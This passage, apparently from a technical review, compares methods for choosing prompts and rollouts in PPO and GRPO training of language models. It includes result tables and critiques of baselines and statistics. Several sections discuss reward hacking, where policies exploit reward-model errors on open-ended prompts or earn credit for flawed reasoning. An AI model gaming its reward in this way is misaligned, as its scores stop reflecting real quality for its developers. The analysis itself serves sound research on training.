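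Most of the paper's results combine Pre-PPO with a second change, training on mathematics and programming first. Together the two changes gained 1.1 to 1.4 points, depending on the model and test set. Human graders gave the combination 67.6 and ordinary PPO 64.4 (p = 0.01). On the larger model, training on mathematics and programming first added only 0.3 points to Pre-PPO's gain, so prompt selection seems to account for most of the improvement there.

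The reported experiments compare Pre-PPO only with the original million prompts and with larger selections, not with a random tenth of the new prompts, which would have been the obvious baseline. Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping 10%. This is some evidence for the ranking, since performance fell as higher-scoring prompts were included, but the same would happen if any large addition of new prompts did harm, whatever their scores. Adding all five million new prompts did not change the score, so a random half million would probably not have raised it by a point either. This is a guess, though, and the experiment would have been simple to run.

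Further analysis suggests that the Pre-PPO filter helped mostly by removing open-ended prompts with unreliable rewards. Shen and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much editing it would take to turn one into another. Where the reward model had no correct solution to compare with, as in creative writing, its rewards reflected large differences between answers but hardly reflected small ones. Pre-PPO removed many of the prompts with large differences. It also removed mathematics and logic prompts with small differences, and putting those back improved the overall score slightly.

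Test scores also kept rising for longer when the scorer was better. On tasks where a program checks the answer, they rose throughout the run. With a generative reward model given a correct solution as its reference, they rose until about step 2,800. With an ordinary reward model, or a generative one whose reference came from the SFT model, they started to fall after about step 2,100.

### Keeping some answers and discarding others

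A reward model's errors vary between answers to the same prompt as well as between prompts. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test and compared the rewards with whether the programs worked. High and low rewards were good guides to correctness, but moderate rewards were much less reliable.

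The PF-PPO method has the policy generate several answers to each prompt, ranks them by reward and trains PPO on only some of them. One version always takes the best answer. Another takes the best answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. A third picks either the best or the worst at random. Everything else in PPO stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested these versions on a programming model with 6.7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. It includes two supervised methods that also select the policy's best answers. RAFT trains the model to imitate these answers, and BOND does something similar over four rounds with a more complex loss.

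| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, the starting point | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| Supervised, best answers (RAFT) | 76.9 | 71.3 | 17.8 |
| Supervised, best answers (BOND) | 80.8 | 75.2 | 30.0 |
| Standard PPO | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO on all answers to each prompt | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PPO on the best answer only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PPO on the best and a random other | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
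| PPO on the best and the worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

PPO performed much worse when trained on only the best answers. On LeetCode, a set of 160 competition problems, the model solved 16.8%, hardly more than before training, while PPO on all the answers reached 29.8%. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with supervised methods, which need only good answers. In PPO, bad answers have negative advantages, which make the policy less likely to produce them. A value function trained on only the best answers will also learn to predict high rewards, so those answers will probably have small advantages and the policy will learn little from them.

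The contrast is not clear-cut, because RAFT also trains only on the best answers and scores within about a point of PPO on the best answers. BOND does far better, so the supervised loss and the number of rounds matter as much as the selection. A supervised method loses nothing by discarding the poor answers, since imitating them would teach the model its own mistakes, but PPO on all the answers gained another 13 points on LeetCode from them. A developer who selects only high-quality text, as is sensible for SFT, would be removing data that PPO needs.

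The gains from the successful filters are small in comparison. The increase from 80.2 to 82.9 on HumanEval is about four more problems solved, and Zhang and colleagues report each method's best score from five passes through the prompts. On LeetCode, the best-and-random version solved about five more problems than PPO trained on all the answers. With a larger model and a wider range of tasks, PF-PPO scored 2.3 points higher than standard PPO on logic and 1.7 higher on instruction following, but 0.2 lower on programming.

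It is also uncertain whether these gains come from removing unreliable rewards. Zhang and colleagues measure reliability by R², the share of the variation in actual correctness that a straight line through the rewards can predict. They first group answers with similar rewards, which tends to raise R². For the SFT policy, R² is 0.886 with all the answers and 0.952 with only the best and worst. With the best answer and a random other one, it is 0.922 in one table and 0.841 in another. The lower value would make the rewards less reliable than with no filter, even though this version had the highest scores on two of the three tests.

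Results in mathematics raise the same doubt. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward model with a check of the final answer, PF-PPO still beat standard PPO, scoring 83.8% against 82.1% on a set of Chinese school problems. A correct checker gives no moderate, unreliable rewards for the filter to avoid. Some of that gain may come from using several answers to the same problem, since the comparison is with standard PPO and not with PPO on all the answers.

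### Filtering rollouts by influence

Reward is a crude guide to what a model will learn from a rollout. Researchers can estimate more directly how training on the rollout would change the model, which they call the rollout's influence. Suppose a model had two parameters and needed to move them by (2, −1) to earn more reward. A rollout whose update would move them by (1, 3) has an influence of 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1, so training on it would push the policy slightly the wrong way. The calculation is the same for real models with billions of parameters. Two gradients, which are lists of the directions in which each parameter should move, are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up.

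Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, use this estimate in a method called iterative influence-based filtering, or IIF. In each round the policy writes its rollouts as usual. IIF then computes the influence of each one, discards some or all of those with negative influence, and runs PPO on the rest. For language models the desired direction is the gradient of

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\hat{A}(x,y)\big],$$

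where Â is the advantage estimate at the last token of rollout y, so the gradient favours rollouts with positive advantages. The average runs over the same rollouts that IIF is about to filter, so the method needs no additional data.

Hu and colleagues discuss the objection that judging a batch by its own average is circular. They argue that individual advantage estimates can be badly wrong while their combined direction is still about right. In a simple grid game, they estimated the true advantages by playing many games to the end. The advantage estimates for the most harmful records had large errors and often the wrong sign, so that good moves were penalized or bad ones rewarded. Discarding such records brings the update closer to what accurate estimates would have produced.

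That argument works for errors that differ from one rollout to the next, but it does not cover the reward hacking that Shen and colleagues found. If a reward model consistently overrates a certain style, the average direction will favour that style too, and the rollouts that push against it will have negative influence. IIF could then remove honest answers and keep hacked ones, and its experiments with language models do not rule this out.

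Those experiments used PPO to train GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. IIF discarded about half the rollouts in each round, which halved the update time, and it needed fewer than half as many rounds to surpass ordinary PPO. Hu and colleagues report that it cut total running time by about a factor of four. IIF also improved on ordinary PPO when they measured toxicity on different prompts with a different detector, so the policy had not merely learned to exploit one classifier. However, toxicity is a narrow target, and detecting it is simpler than judging whether an answer is helpful, as some reward models must.

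IIF estimates a sample's effect only on the next update. Its successor, *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, follows that effect over several rounds of training. In a simulated moon landing, some samples seemed harmful in the short term but helped the policy later. The paper's filter, RINSE, runs PPO for a few rounds, estimates each sample's effect on the policy at the end of those rounds, removes the most harmful samples and trains again on the rest. On a toxicity task with the same language model, RINSE was on average more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF.

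The same paper reports less favorable running times for IIF in six control tasks, such as simulated walking and landing. IIF always needed fewer samples than PPO to reach the same performance, but it took less time in only four tasks. In the other two, both IIF and RINSE were slower than PPO, with IIF taking 33% longer in the worst case. The time saved on updates does not always make up for the time spent computing influence.

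Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, apply influence to mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. Their method, I-PPO, computes the gradient of the SFT loss on a separate validation set of worked solutions that people prefer. It keeps a rollout only if its PPO update points in a similar direction, and it gives more weight to rollouts with higher influence. Unlike a perplexity filter, I-PPO recomputes the SFT gradient as the policy changes and compares it with the update each rollout would cause.

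Shu, Zhang and Hullman tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with rewards based on the final answer. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, 40.3% of sampled answers from Rho-1B, the smallest model, were right with PPO and 46.1% with I-PPO. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share rose from 59.1% to 69.9%. Across the models, tasks and measures in the main table, the improvement was statistically significant in 36 of 45 cases. Part of the advantage may come from the worked solutions, which ordinary PPO does not use during this stage. The gains were smaller with only half of the validation set.

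The filter also picked up flawed reasoning in rollouts with correct answers. Among these rollouts, the ones with negative influence more often reached the answer through faulty steps, nonsense or missing steps. A reward based only on the final answer can't detect this, because it gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound solution. GPT-4o labelled the rollouts, and it agreed with people on 93 of 100 sampled rollouts.

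### Random removal of prompts and of rollouts

Random removal seems harmless in Lu and colleagues' study but harmful in some of the influence studies. The results do not conflict, because the studies remove different things at different points in training.

Lu and colleagues removed questions before PPO began. They trained every model for 200 steps with a batch size of 32, which comes to 6,400 rollouts if each batch contains one answer per question, so removing a fifth of the questions at random does not shorten training. The policy draws its questions from a slightly smaller but otherwise similar pool, and the reward model makes the same kinds of error on them. Little should change unless the remaining pool is so small that the policy keeps seeing the same questions. The finding therefore applies to a mild reduction with the amount of training held fixed, and provides little evidence about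 keeping only a fifth or a tenth of the prompts.

Removing rollouts at random, after the policy has written them, leaves less information for each update. If the rollouts in a batch are independent, the random error in their average gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is the number of rollouts. Dropping half of them makes this error about 41% larger and saves compute only in the update itself.

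Hu and colleagues found that random filtering did significantly worse than full PPO in their control tasks, but they do not state a corresponding result for the language model. In Shu and colleagues' experiments with Rho-1B, discarding a random half of the rollouts gave consistently worse results than I-PPO. They do not discuss whether it was also worse than ordinary PPO, so we cannot conclude from this result alone that random removal hurts. The result does show that I-PPO's gains do not come simply from training on fewer rollouts.

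A prompt filter therefore only has to beat a random subset of prompts. A rollout filter could beat a random half of the rollouts and still do worse than no filter, because discarding half at random already puts PPO at a disadvantage. It also has to beat PPO on all the rollouts, either in final performance or in the compute needed to reach it. PF-PPO includes the comparison with PPO on all the rollouts in programming, but not the one with a random subset. IIF includes both in the control tasks.

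### Why filters on stored text can miss harmful prompts

In PPO with a learned reward model, a prompt can harm the policy because the reward model misjudges the policy's answers to it. Perplexity under a fixed scoring model does not depend on the reward model. Two questions can therefore have the same perplexity and length even though the reward model prefers correct answers to one and confident nonsense in response to the other. Training on the first question improves the policy and training on the second makes it worse, but no rule based on perplexity or length can separate them.

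If a developer replaces the reward model, the prompts that harm training may change while the perplexity ranking stays the same. Lu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared the fifth of questions that SEAM ranked worst for each of three pairings of policy and reward model. Any two of these sets shared between 64% and 72% of their questions, whereas random sets would have shared 20%. So around a third of the questions that SEAM would remove change from one pairing to another. All three pairings used the same base model and data from the same forum, and models with less in common would probably share fewer problem questions.

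The large overlap also suggests that text filters might help. If some questions mislead every reward model in the study, the cause may lie partly in the questions themselves. Reward models learn from a limited set of comparisons and might do worse on unusual text. If so, removing high-perplexity questions would remove some of the harmful ones. One could test this by counting how many of the questions with the lowest SEAM scores also have high perplexity, but Lu and colleagues do not report that number.

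Shen and colleagues' findings make it less likely that perplexity would be enough. The prompts they found harmful were those on which the policy scored too well, and many were open-ended writing tasks. A request for a poem about autumn can be short and easy to predict but still lead to reward hacking, because the reward model has no correct poem to compare with. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would keep this prompt. A rule that keeps long prompts might remove it, but for a reason unrelated to reward hacking. Labelling prompts by task would identify it more reliably, without scoring each prompt with a language model.

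Identifying these prompts with the reward model takes more computation than filtering by perplexity. Pre-PPO ranks prompts using the rewards of the policy's answers, so five million prompts require generating at least five million answers. A perplexity filter needs only one pass over existing text. It could therefore be worth using even if it removed only some of the harmful prompts, provided that training on the remaining prompts worked better than training on a random subset of the same size.

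These six studies don't show how selecting data by perplexity, by length or at random would compare in PPO with a learned reward model. A direct test would run PPO with one reward model on equal subsets chosen by PPL-Top, PPL-Middle, length and random selection, and then have people or an independent judge compare the results. It would also need to control for answer length, since a reward model may favour long answers whichever prompts the developer selects. The studies that compare these rules with random selection, including *IRDS*, use automatically checked answers, which removes most of the reward-model error and leaves prompt difficulty as the main concern.

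## Head-to-head experiments with automatically checked answers

In GRPO on mathematics problems, subsets chosen by perplexity usually did about as well as random ones or slightly better. They did much better on one model and worse on medical questions. Subsets of the longest items did worse than random ones in almost every comparison. The experiments kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the prompts.

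### Gains of up to two points on three models

Tang and colleagues used each rule to select a fifth of DAPO-Math, a pool of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained three models for 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The scores below are averages over five tests: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (a difficult school competition), MATH500 (mathematics problems), GPQA (science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

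| Training data | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 52.8 | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| Random 20% | 56.3 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| PPL-Top 20% | 57.3 | 52.4 | 30.9 |
| PPL-Middle 20% | 57.5 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| LIMR 20% | 58.2 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| LearnAlign 20% | 58.7 | 55.0 | 33.9 |
| DEPO 20% | 61.4 | 57.9 | 36.7 |
| Full pool | 61.7 | 58.2 | 37.3 |

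LIMR, LearnAlign and DEPO are selection methods made for RLVR. LIMR, which Li, Zou and Liu published in 2025, first trains on the pool, then keeps the problems whose reward history best fits the model's overall progress. LearnAlign combines gradients from a short training run with the model's success rate on each problem. DEPO, Tang and colleagues' own method, thins out similar problems, then favours those the model solves about half the time.

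Both perplexity rules beat random selection on all three models, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. They also scored higher in 27 of 30 comparisons on individual tests. These are weaker evidence than 30 independent comparisons would be, because they come from only six perplexity runs and three random ones.

Tang and colleagues call the performance of the perplexity rules relatively poor, and suggest that SFT and reinforcement learning have mismatched objectives. The rules did perform poorly compared with training on the full pool. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the full pool gained 8.9 points over the model before fine-tuning, while PPL-Middle gained 4.7 and the random fifth gained 3.5. But neither perplexity rule gave lower accuracy than random selection.

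The fixed number of steps affects how to read these scores. A run of 1,000 steps draws 256,000 prompts, so the model sees each problem in a 20% subset about 75 times, compared with 15 times for the full pool. If the model soon solves every problem in a subset, it will learn nothing from the remaining repetitions.

Tang and colleagues also tested random selection within each batch, starting from the DEPO subset and skipping prompts at random until 40% of the rollouts remained. The average score fell from 61.4 to 56.7 on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and by five to six points on the other two models. With the same number of rollouts, skipping the prompts that looked least promising from recent rollouts lowered the average by at most 0.6 points.

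### The length rule and three more models

Of these comparisons, only the one by Li and colleagues, in *IRDS*, includes a length rule for choosing prompts. They selected 10%, 20% or 30% of the 40,309 problems in DeepScaleR and trained three other models on each subset. They scored each trained model by its share of correct answers on 3,230 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model and share of the pool | Random | Longest | PPL-Top | PPL-Middle | LIMR |
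|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10% | 54.7 | 51.5 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20% | 56.2 | 53.9 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, 30% | 58.0 | 56.0 | 63.1 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 10% | 45.4 | 41.3 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20% | 46.5 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 46.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 30% | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 48.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10% | 21.1 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 21.2 | 21.1 |
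| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20% | 22.1 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 30% | 22.4 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 23.0 |

On Qwen3-4B, PPL-Middle beat random selection by about seven points at every budget, a far larger gain than on any model that Tang and colleagues trained. PPL-Top beat random selection by four to five points. On Qwen3-1.7B, PPL-Middle scored less than a point above random selection, and PPL-Top scored slightly below it. On the Llama model, PPL-Top scored below random selection at all three budgets, and PPL-Middle scored within a point of it.

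Choosing the longest items scored lower than choosing at random in eight of the nine rows, by two to four points on the Qwen models. It scored higher only on Llama at 30%, by 0.2 points, and that lead is doubtful. The overall score is supposed to be an average weighted by the number of problems in each test. The table's figures at 20% match the scores Li and colleagues list for the separate tests, but several at 10% and 30% do not. When recalculated from the separate tests, the Llama scores at 30% are 22.2 for the longest items and 22.8 for the random subset.

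The recalculation changes none of the perplexity rules' wins and losses, but it does affect the method that the paper promotes. That method's reported score on Qwen3-4B at 10% is 63.8. Recalculating from the separate tests gives 61.1, which would put it behind both LIMR and PPL-Middle. One of the published numbers must be wrong.

OlympiadBench dominates the overall score because of the weighting. It supplies 2,322 of the 3,230 problems, and 1,648 of its problems are in Chinese, so more than half of the score depends on problems in Chinese. If all six tests counted equally, PPL-Top and PPL-Middle would be about level on Qwen3-4B at 20%, five points ahead of random selection. On Qwen3-1.7B, PPL-Middle's 0.2-point lead would become a 1.2-point deficit.

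The length rule's losses also come mostly from OlympiadBench and the smaller competition tests. At the 20% subset size, training on the longest items beat random selection on MATH500 by 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.2 for Qwen3-1.7B, but trailed it on OlympiadBench by 3.1 and 4.5 points. A developer who tested only on MATH500 would have concluded that selecting by length works.

Li and colleagues tested the models trained on 20% subsets on programming and reading comprehension as well. The ranking there looks quite different.

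| Average of three other tests | Random | Longest | PPL-Top | PPL-Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Random selection was best on Qwen3-4B, the model on which perplexity had helped most in mathematics, and worst on the other two. This could equally be a real trade-off or noise. Every LiveCodeBench score is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 problems with one attempt at each. If so, a difference of three problems would shift the three-test average by one percentage point.

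### Compute for choosing the subset

LIMR matched or beat both perplexity rules in both studies, except on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 10%, where it scored 0.1 points below PPL-Middle. It beat random selection by two to three points in Tang and colleagues' experiments and by four to nearly eight points on the two Qwen3 models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was within 0.6 points of the random subset.

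That advantage takes a lot of compute, because LIMR has to train on the pool to find out which problems to keep. On Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues measured 567.5 GPU-hours for the selection. Training on the chosen 20% took 8.2 hours on eight GPUs, or about 66 GPU-hours. At that rate, two passes over the entire pool would take about 330 GPU-hours, well under the time for selection alone. In Tang and colleagues' table, training on the entire pool also scored 3.5 to 4.7 points higher than training on the LIMR subset. LIMR could still make sense for a developer who trains many models on the same subset.

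Whether selecting by perplexity is a good use of compute depends on the model. If selection really takes the reported 47.6 GPU-hours, a developer could use the same total compute to train Qwen3-4B on a random 34% of the pool instead of a perplexity-selected 20%. Perplexity would still be the better choice on this model, since PPL-Middle scored 62.3 with 10% of the pool and random selection scored 58.0 with 30%. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, a random 30% beat either perplexity rule at 20%, so the compute for scoring would probably be better used for more training.

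### Perplexity of the question, measured during training

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, used the policy itself to measure the perplexity of the question alone. This requires one pass over the question, without a stored answer or a rollout, and it took negligible time compared with generating rollouts.

They first checked whether such a score reflects difficulty by comparing each DAPO-Math question's perplexity with the model's success rate over 16 attempts. Across six models, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from −0.17 for Qwen3-4B to −0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. Models therefore tend to fail more often on questions with higher perplexity. These correlations are weak, though with thousands of problems even a weak correlation is statistically significant.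 Squaring them gives 0.03 to 0.05, so the perplexity ranking accounts for only 3 to 5% of the variation in the difficulty ranking and is little help in predicting whether a model can solve a particular question.

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the 20% of questions with the lowest perplexity, the 20% with the highest, and a random 20%. With low-perplexity questions, rewards rose faster, but the model also sooner got all eight rollouts on a question right, which gives GRPO no training signal from that question. With high-perplexity questions, progress was slower, but the model's answers stayed more varied and it eventually scored higher on AIME 2024. The random subset gave results between the two.

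So a short training run would favour low-perplexity questions and a long one would favour high-perplexity questions. But the evidence for the later lead is thin, because it comes from one model and a competition with a few dozen problems. For two other Qwen models, the paper describes the early lead of low-perplexity questions but no later lead for high-perplexity ones. Llama-3.1-8B learned poorly from both groups because the problems were too hard for it.

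For both Qwen and Llama models, the questions with the highest perplexity also contain more non-English text. PPL-Top therefore selects partly by language when it is applied to questions. A developer with a multilingual pool might want to rank each language separately.

The method that Sun and colleagues built on these observations, PREPO, moves through the perplexity range during training. At each step it draws a batch B of 1,280 questions, sorts them by perplexity under the current policy, and keeps K = 256 neighbours in the sorted list. If ρ is the fraction of training completed, the number of questions it skips from the low end is

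$$\ell(\rho) = \big\lfloor \rho\,(|B| - K) \big\rfloor .$$

At the start, PREPO takes the 256 questions in the batch with the lowest perplexity. Halfway through, it skips the lowest 512 and takes the middle fifth, which is PPL-Middle applied within the batch. By the end, it skips the lowest 1,024 and takes the top fifth, as PPL-Top would.

PREPO also weights each rollout in the update by the average entropy of its tokens, divided by the batch average. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spread its probability over the possible next tokens, so answers that the policy was unsure about count for more. This slows the loss of variety that comes with easy questions.

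The baseline also keeps 256 of the 1,280 questions at each step but chooses them at random. Scores are averages over four mathematics tests for the Qwen models and two for Llama.

| Model | Random: score | Random: rollouts | PREPO: score | PREPO: rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.39 | 716,000 | 35.61 | 304,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.86 | 3.0 million | 36.23 | 1.1 million |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.45 | 905,000 | 39.59 | 540,000 |
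| Qwen3-4B | 71.33 | 553,000 | 75.99 | 348,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.61 | 266,000 | 36.55 | 115,000 |

PREPO matched or beat random selection on every model with 37% to 63% fewer rollouts. Both methods generate the same number of rollouts per step, so the reduction comes from running fewer steps, and its size depends on when each run stopped. The accuracy gains are about five points on Qwen3-4B and six on Llama, but small on the Qwen2.5 models.

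It is much less clear that perplexity produces these gains. Sun and colleagues tested the perplexity schedule without the entropy weights, using as many rollouts as PREPO used. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the schedule alone reached an average final accuracy of 36.8, nearly three points below random selection, although random selection used more rollouts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the schedule's scores on all four tests match those of random selection to two decimal places. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so one row is probably a copy of the other. That leaves only the Qwen2.5-Math-7B ablation usable, and there adding the entropy weights to the schedule raised the average by almost three points.

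### Seven mathematics problems and ten medical questions

Most of these experiments use mathematics problems for training. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* also covers medical exam questions, with very small subsets. In mathematics, Wu and colleagues picked 7 or 14 problems from a pool of 350 in MATH500 and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on them with GRPO. They tested the trained model on the remaining 150 problems and on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. One perplexity rule kept the questions with the highest perplexity, and the other ranked questions by the perplexity of the model's own answers. For random selection, they averaged the results of five separate draws.

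Selecting by question perplexity and selecting by answer perplexity each beat the random-selection average on both tests, with seven problems and with 14. On MATH500 with seven problems, question perplexity scored 60.0%, answer perplexity 55.3% and random selection 53.7%. With 14 problems, answer perplexity scored 62.0%, question perplexity 58.0% and random selection 54.5%. Question perplexity also beat random selection by one to two points on two larger models from other families.

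In the medical experiments, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 10 or 20 questions chosen from a pool of about 10,000, then tested on five sets of medical questions. Both perplexity rules did worse than the random average in all 20 comparisons. With ten training questions, the model scored 45.3% on the main test using random selection, 44.0% using question perplexity and 40.8% using answer perplexity. It had scored 32.9% before training, so all three methods improved it.

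The model, rather than the subject, may explain the reversal, since both changed. Qwen3-1.7B is also the model on which PPL-Top did slightly worse than random selection in mathematics in Li and colleagues' experiments. Training Qwen3-1.7B on the same small sets of mathematics problems would help separate the two explanations. Results from subsets this small are also a poor guide to results from subsets of thousands of examples.

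### Differences too small to trust

Li and colleagues trained each combination of model, rule and budget once, with one random seed. Averaging over 16 attempts per problem in their tests, and 32 in Tang and colleagues', reduces random variation in a finished model's answers but not variation between training runs.

*DataFlex-RL* compared eight selection and reweighting methods with uniform sampling under one shared GRPO recipe. Training on uniformly sampled data improved Qwen2.5-7B by 7.76 points. The eight methods' average scores lay within about a point of one another, and none differed from uniform sampling by more than the statistical uncertainty. That uncertainty can be large. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement from GRPO itself ran from 7.75 to 12.33 points. The method that appeared best could also change with the choice of benchmarks. These results don't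 prove that the methods are equivalent, since a small real difference would have gone undetected.

By that standard, a lead of one or two points from a single run is weak evidence. All of perplexity's gains in Tang and colleagues' table are that small, as are all of its gains and most of its losses on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama in the *IRDS* results. The seven-point gain on Qwen3-4B is stronger evidence because it appeared in three separate sets of training runs, one for each budget. The runs are not fully independent, since the 10% of problems nearest the median are also in the 20% and 30% subsets, but chance in training is unlikely to produce the same large gap three times. The length rule's losses on the Qwen models are probably also real, since it lost by two to four points in all six comparisons.

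Even a real gain on Qwen3-4B may come from the model finishing its answers sooner rather than getting better at mathematics. Li and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens in both training and testing. After training on the random 20%, Qwen3-4B solved 22.7% of AIME 2024. Sun and colleagues report 53.3% for Qwen3-4B before any training, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The two teams did not test under identical conditions, but the gap is so large that many answers probably hit the 4,096-token limit. If so, a subset that happened to teach the model to finish sooner would raise its score considerably. To settle this, Li and colleagues would have to report how many answers hit the limit after each kind of training.

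Tang and colleagues tested each model every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the five tests, so each reported average is the highest of about 20. Taking the highest of several noisy measurements inflates the result, especially for runs whose scores fluctuate more. Because they treated every method this way, the ranking is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Their procedure would also hide any decline late in training, which could matter for a subset that the model trains on 75 times.

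### Baselines in papers about other methods

In all of these papers, a new method outperforms the baselines of perplexity, length and random selection. Results for the DEPO subset show how much such comparisons can depend on who runs the experiment. In Tang and colleagues' paper, the DEPO subset beats LIMR by three to four points on every model. When Li and colleagues used it as a baseline at 20%, it did slightly worse than LIMR on both Qwen models and was about level with PPL-Middle on Qwen3-4B (62.8 to 62.9). Li and colleagues had implemented only the part of DEPO that runs before training, and they took each problem's difficulty from an existing file instead of measuring it with the model.

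There is less reason to doubt the comparison between perplexity and random selection, because researchers promoting a third method have little stake in which of the two comes second. But they also have little reason to make either perform as well as it can. None of them reports, for example, trying several scoring models for PPL-Top or several bands around the median for PPL-Middle, so a carefully tuned perplexity rule might do better than it did in these experiments.

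A random baseline may also be stronger when the subset is redrawn during training. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a random tenth of the data, redrawn at each phase, scored 68.0 after 1,000 steps, compared with 69.4 for the full data. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a fixed random fifth of the data finished five to eight points below those trained on the full pool. The models and data differ, so the comparison is loose, but redrawing the subset exposes the model to more problems over the whole run. A perplexity rule that beats a fixed random subset by a point might not beat one that is redrawn.

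The two large comparisons of PPL-Top and PPL-Middle may not test the same rules. Tang and colleagues select the data with the highest or middle perplexity, but they don't say which text they score or which model they score it with. Li and colleagues score each answer given its problem, and those answers may be only numbers. PPL-Middle gained about one point in one study and seven in the other. That difference could come from the text being scored, as well as from different models, problems and amounts of training.

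## Studies that apply one rule to both kinds of training

The SFT and GRPO results so far come from different teams, with different models, data and tests. In *Unified Data Selection*, Li and colleagues tried the length rule at both stages, and it beat random selection by 5.2 points in SFT and by 0.6 in GRPO. Much of this drop probably has causes other than the rule failing to transfer.

### The High-Entropy Sum

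Li and colleagues tested length as a baseline for a score of their own, the High-Entropy Sum (HES). It uses the entropy at each token position t,

$$H_t = -\sum_j P_t(j)\,\log P_t(j),$$

where P_t(j) is the probability that the model gives to token j. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 if it hesitates evenly between two, and 1.61 if it hesitates evenly between five. In long mathematical solutions, only about one position in 200 has an entropy above 1.6. Li and colleagues regard these positions as forks in the reasoning, where the model has to choose how to go on. HES adds up the entropies of the most uncertain 0.5% of an answer's tokens:

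$$\mathrm{HES}(y) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top }0.5\%} H_t .$$

The score depends heavily on length, because 0.5% of a 2,000-token answer is 10 tokens and 0.5% of a 20,000-token answer is 100. In SFT on mathematics, selecting by the total entropy of all tokens gave 29.2, almost the same as the length rule's 29.1. Selecting by average entropy, which removes the effect of length, gave 25.5, compared with 23.9 for random selection. Average entropy is the closest measure in the study to perplexity, since it is the average negative log-probability expected if the model wrote the text itself. Li and colleagues tested average entropy only in SFT.

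They also compared the highest and lowest HES scores within groups of answers of similar length. High HES gave much better results among short answers (15.6 against 5.5) and medium ones (24.3 against 16.6), but the difference among long answers was only 0.3 points. So HES has a benefit beyond that of length, mainly when the answers are not already long.

When Qwen3-14B wrote 512 answers to each of a set of competition problems, the wrong answers had a higher HES on average than the correct ones, so a high HES is not a sign that an answer is correct. The rule favours high scores only among answers already known or assumed to be correct.

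### Three stages, three models

In the first stage, SFT, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a fifth of about 100,000 worked solutions. In the second, rejection fine-tuning, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 32 answers to each DeepScaleR problem and then trained on some of its correct answers with the ordinary SFT loss. In the third, GRPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote 32 rollouts per problem, and each update used half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. The selection rules chose only among the correct rollouts, and the wrong ones were sampled at random.

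The scores are averages over seven sets of competition problems.

| Stage | Random | Longest | Highest HES | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, a fifth of the examples | 23.86 | 29.05 | 31.34 | 31.83 |
| Own correct answers, two per problem | 28.92 | 28.80 | 30.10 | – |
| GRPO, half of the rollouts | 17.51 | 18.08 | 19.26 | 18.34 |

HES beat random selection at every stage, by 7.5, 1.2 and 1.8 points. In GRPO it also beat training on all the rollouts by 0.9 points, but that lead depends heavily on one test, the 2024 Harvard–MIT tournament. On the other six tests, the lead averages 0.4 points.

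The length rule's SFT gain is better supported by comparison, since the rule beat random selection on all seven tests. Su and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where selecting the longest answers lowered scores by seven points. The results may differ because Li and colleagues used long reasoning traces and allowed 32,768 tokens per answer in testing, so a base model could learn to reason at length and had room to do so.

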